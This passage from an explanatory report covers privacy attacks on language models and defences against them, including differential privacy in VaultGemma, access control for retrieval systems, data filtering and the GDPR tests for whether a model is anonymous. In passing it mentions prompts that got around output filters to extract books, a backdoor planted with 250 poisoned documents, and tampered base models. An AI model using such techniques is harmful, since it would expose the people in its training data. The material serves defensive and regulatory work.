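| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues report that VaultGemma performs about as well as models trained without differential privacy five years earlier. Privacy may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used Gemma 2's data and older training recipe. General knowledge suffered most, as one would expect, because the noise DP-SGD adds can hide a fact that appears in only a few sequences, just as it can hide a private detail. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) examines a related drawback, the tendency of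 models to make false statements.

The training also took a lot of computation. The developers ran 100,000 steps of about 518,000 sequences each on 2,048 of Google's specialized chips. That comes to roughly 53 trillion tokens, or four times the size of the dataset.

In return, the model reproduced very little of its training text. Sinha and colleagues prompted it with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no exact or near matches, whereas every earlier Gemma model had some. The test measured only extraction, so the evidence for protection against membership inference is the mathematical bound.

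A developer can avoid most of this expense by using differential privacy only during fine-tuning. Sinha and colleagues warn that this can create a false sense of security, because the base model may already have memorized personal details during pre-training. The warning matters less to a hospital that only wants to protect its own notes, as long as the base model wasn't trained on them.

### Why one person may need more protection than one record

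VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence at a time. If a text appears in k sequences, ε can grow to k times its stated value. At a false positive rate of 1%, a second copy would raise the maximum detection rate from 7.4% to 54.6%, and a third would leave no useful limit. Sinha and colleagues say their training mixture included some documents up to seven times and that the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate. The guarantee can also weaken for a long document split across several sequences, or for a person whose name and telephone number appear at the bottom of forty emails.

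The real exposure may be much smaller than this calculated upper bound, and the extraction test found nothing even though the training data contained repeats. But someone who appears in forty emails can't rely on ε = 2.

The remedy is to protect people instead of records. A hospital could combine the gradients from all of a patient's notes and clip the total, so that no patient contributes more than C however many notes they have. This reduces accuracy more than protecting records does. If 10,000 notes come from 500 patients, the total contains 500 clipped contributions instead of 10,000, so the same noise is up to 20 times as large relative to the total. This method also requires grouping records by person. A hospital can use patient numbers, although one patient's notes may mention a relative, but someone who crawls the web has no reliable way to group pages by person.

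Repetition also weakens differential privacy's guarantee against poisoning. The guarantee limits how much one added document can affect the model, but adding 250 poisoned documents, which were enough for the backdoors described earlier, would multiply ε by 250.

### Cheaper measures

The table lists the measured effects of several less demanding defences. The percentages for fine-tuned models are true positive rates at a 1% false positive rate.

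| Measure | Measured effect | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates before pre-training | Attacks on Pythia models became slightly weaker | Attacks on text that appears once |
| One fine-tuning pass instead of three | EZ-MIA found 54.1% of members in GPT-2-XL, down from 90.2% | EZ-MIA |
| LoRA instead of full fine-tuning | EZ-MIA found 17.6% of members in Llama-2, down from 99.0% | EZ-MIA, less often |
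| Hiding token probabilities | An AUC of 0.61 for PETAL's estimated probabilities, against 0.69 for real ones | PETAL, the quiz attack and extraction |
| Telling a retrieval system not to discuss its context | Direct questions found fewer members but gave fewer false alarms | Questions about a document's contents |

Removing duplicates probably does more against extraction than against detection, since models are much more likely to reproduce text that appeared many times in their training data. But removing only exact duplicates misses text that is nearly the same, such as a standard letter with a new date. CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), a guide from the French data protection authority, therefore recommends removing approximate duplicates too. This takes more computation and risks deleting documents with small but important differences.

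The guide also suggests using a smaller model, and removing rare records or merging them into broader groups, since models tend to memorize unusual people's records first. Removing the rare records completely protects the people in them. But a hospital that deletes the records of its few patients with an uncommon disease will get a model that is worse at recognizing it. The next most unusual patients may also become the easiest to detect.

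Hiding token probabilities stops attacks that need exact losses, such as EZ-MIA, unless the attacker can obtain the weights. Developers who publish the weights therefore can't use this defence. It has almost no effect on a chatbot's users, but customers who use the probabilities to check a model's confidence would lose them.

Output filters, which block replies that match training text, have the same limitation. They can miss near-copies, and people can sometimes bypass them with prompts. Researchers got around the safeguards on two commercial models this way when they extracted books.

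### Protecting a retrieval database

For a retrieval system, the most effective measure is ordinary access control. Before searching, the system checks which documents the user may read and excludes the rest. A competitor who asks a law firm's assistant about a merger agreement gets the same answer whether or not the agreement is on file, because the agreement never reaches the model. Access control doesn't require retraining the language model.

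This defence takes work to maintain, because every chunk of text needs the permissions of the document it came from, including chunks in old copies of the database. The defence fails if everyone in the firm can read everything, or if the assistant runs every search from a single account that can. It also doesn't stop an attack by an employee who is entitled to read the agreement. Limiting the number of questions can slow an outsider who gets past the permissions, but MEntA needs only five.

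Filtering suspicious questions is a weaker defence. A filter can catch questions that ask directly whether a document is in the database, but GPT-4o, used as a filter, missed nearly all of the ordinary-looking questions in the interrogation attack.

Differential privacy is also possible here, but strong protection greatly reduces accuracy. *ScoreShield* (2026) applies it to the similarity scores that a retrieval system uses to choose documents. With Gemma 3 12B and a database of 22,880 entries, answers were 55.5% accurate without the protection and 39.4% accurate at ε = 1. The baseline was about 46%, which is probably the model's accuracy without any documents. If so, retrieval at ε = 1 gave less accurate answers than no retrieval at all. Accuracy recovered to 55.0% at ε = 100 and δ = 0.01, but those settings guarantee practically no privacy.

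### Keeping secrets and saboteurs out of the training data

Removing credentials and identifiers, such as account numbers, before training breaks the link between extracted text and fraud, because the model can't reproduce an account number it wasn't trained on. This holds even if the attacker can still detect which documents the developer used.

In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, published draft advice on how to do this with web data. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* suggest that developers skip sites that routinely contain certain kinds of personal data, then filter what they collect by its format and replace some of it with synthetic data. Format-based filters suit credentials well, and before training, a developer could run the same kind of scan as Truffle Security.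 Whoever finds a working key should also ask its owner to cancel it.

Names and circumstances are harder to filter. A note about "the only heart surgeon on the island" identifies someone without containing a name or a number. AI agents can now work out who wrote a set of posts even with the direct identifiers removed. Heavy filtering also removes useful training data, since a customer-service model has to learn how people write addresses and order numbers. Developers can instead replace the real details with invented ones in the same format, so the model can still learn the pattern.

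Blanking out details in a note before training does not prevent membership inference. Someone with a copy of the original note could blank out the same details and test whether the model was trained on what is left.

The useful checks against poisoning come before training. A developer who downloads images or documents from a published list can compare each file's digital fingerprint with the one recorded when the list was made, and reject anything that has changed. The EDPB's draft also recommends using reliable sources, recording when the data was collected and validating it, mainly for accuracy. A fingerprint only shows that a file is unchanged, so it doesn't help if the file was malicious from the beginning. A web crawl collects too many pages to inspect them all, and a few hundred malicious ones may be enough to poison a model.

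Base models need similar checks, because a tampered one can make private fine-tuning data much easier to detect. The simplest precaution is to download a model from its original developer and verify its fingerprint. CNIL's Genmod tool, updated in August 2026, traces which open-weight models derive from which others. This history can reveal that a model passed through an unknown account on the way to Hugging Face, which is a reason for caution, but not whether that account altered the weights to expose somebody's records.

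### Testing for leaks before release

Developers can use membership attacks to measure how much a model leaks before anyone else has access to it. Unlike outsiders, they control the training data. A hospital about to fine-tune a model could proceed as follows.

1. It sets aside a random half of a sample of patients, so that the two halves differ only by chance.
2. It trains the model on everyone else, along with some invented records whose membership it also decides at random.
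3. It runs the strongest attacks it can afford, including ones that compare the tuned model with the base model.
4. It reports the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, for patients as well as for single notes.

Such a test can also expose a mistake in a privacy guarantee. Rearranging the earlier bound gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

If an attack finds 20% of members at a 1% false positive rate, ε must be at least 3.0 when δ is negligible. A developer who had promised ε = 2 would know something was wrong, most likely in the code that clips gradients or adds noise. They would need many test records to be sure, since 1% of 1,000 non-members is only ten.

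Testing a model with attacks can give strong evidence that it leaks, but much weaker evidence that it is safe. A hospital that tried only the plain loss attack could miss most of the members that EZ-MIA would find. It could also miss people by testing only a sample. If it measures the risk to 500 randomly chosen patients and finds none who are highly exposed, the true share could still be as high as 0.6% at the 95% confidence level, or 600 people in a dataset of 100,000.

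### PANAME

Many companies don't have the staff to build such tests. CNIL's *PANAME* page, which introduces a project to help them, explains that the research is scattered and technical, published code often needs a lot of work before a business can use it, and there was no common way to write the tests. CNIL started the project in June 2025 with the research institute Inria, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and PEReN, a French government unit specializing in digital regulation. The partners gave themselves 18 months. According to a CNIL document from March 2026, they aim to make some of these tests effective and cheap to run.

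The partners finished the first version of PANAME roughly on schedule. *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA* (Lausson, 2026) dates it to 7 December 2026. *PANAME* (Aubard, 2026) reports that the partners announced it that day at an event on AI evaluation and that CNIL put it online on 8 December.

PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models) is an open-source library that connects to a model, loads the test data, runs an attack, calculates measures of risk and writes a report. According to Data Governance Signal, the attacks include membership inference, attribute inference and the reconstruction of training data, with or without access to the model's weights. The library works with models on a company's own computers and models accessed over the internet. About thirty companies tried it before release.

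A shared library should make results easier to compare, and a regulator can more easily check a test that it helped to write. But the user still has to supply the records, and a company that tests its model on old members and new non-members will get the same misleading scores as the early research did. CNIL warns, in a passage that Aubard quotes, that a negative result can't definitively rule out a leak. The partners plan a scientific challenge and, in early 2027, a workshop.

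### When a model counts as anonymous

These tests matter legally in Europe because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous data. If a trained model counts as anonymous, the developer can share and run it without treating the model itself as a store of personal data. The Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) how to decide whether a model is anonymous, and the EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, adopted on 17 December 2024.

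The opinion rejects the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. To count as anonymous, the model has to meet two conditions for every person in the training data:

- the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about them directly from the model is insignificant
- the likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant

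Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The relevant factors include cost, time, the available technology, and whether the model is public or limited to a few employees. The EDPB sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant" and doesn't require a particular value of ε.

The opinion requires the test to be met "for any data subject", so a low average risk would not be enough if a few patients were highly exposed. It says membership inference may be possible in realistic scenarios and lists it among the attacks a developer might test against. It also says that a model isn't anonymous if someone can obtain information about identifiable people in its training data by reasonably likely means. "This woman was a patient at an HIV clinic" seems to fit that description, though the opinion doesn't say outright that one successful membership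 test makes a model personal data.

CNIL's guide takes a similar approach. It expects developers to test their models against attacks in most cases, and recommends starting with the easiest attacks. If one succeeds, the developer can stop testing and treat all the kinds of data in the training set as extractable. One model the guide says should be tested is a neural network that recognizes household appliances from electricity use. If only a few homes in the training data had a certain appliance, the network may be noticeably more confident about those homes, and someone could work out which households were in the data.

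The EDPB also expects developers to document how they chose and filtered the data, what privacy techniques they used, who tested the model and what the tests found. If a regulator can't confirm from this documentation that the protection is effective, it may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. According to the opinion, passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks in that test.

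A model that isn't anonymous can still be legal, but its developer needs a lawful basis for using the data and has to respect people's rights over it. CNIL also says that using a system that contains such a model may fall outside the GDPR if the system protects the model well enough, but this always requires attack tests.

The rules may change under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which was adopted as a draft on 7 July 2026 and was open for comment until 30 October. It would replace the 2014 guidance on which part of the opinion relies, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), a law firm's summary. The draft takes account of a September 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court, according to IDPC's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026), a notice from Malta's regulator. Under the draft, the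 same data can be personal for one organization and anonymous for another, depending on what each could realistically do with it. By that logic, a model might be anonymous for a customer who sees only its replies but personal data for the developer who holds the weights and the training records.

EU governments also want to make it easier to train AI on personal data. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that on 21 October 2026 the governments agreed on a common negotiating position, which does not change any law by itself.
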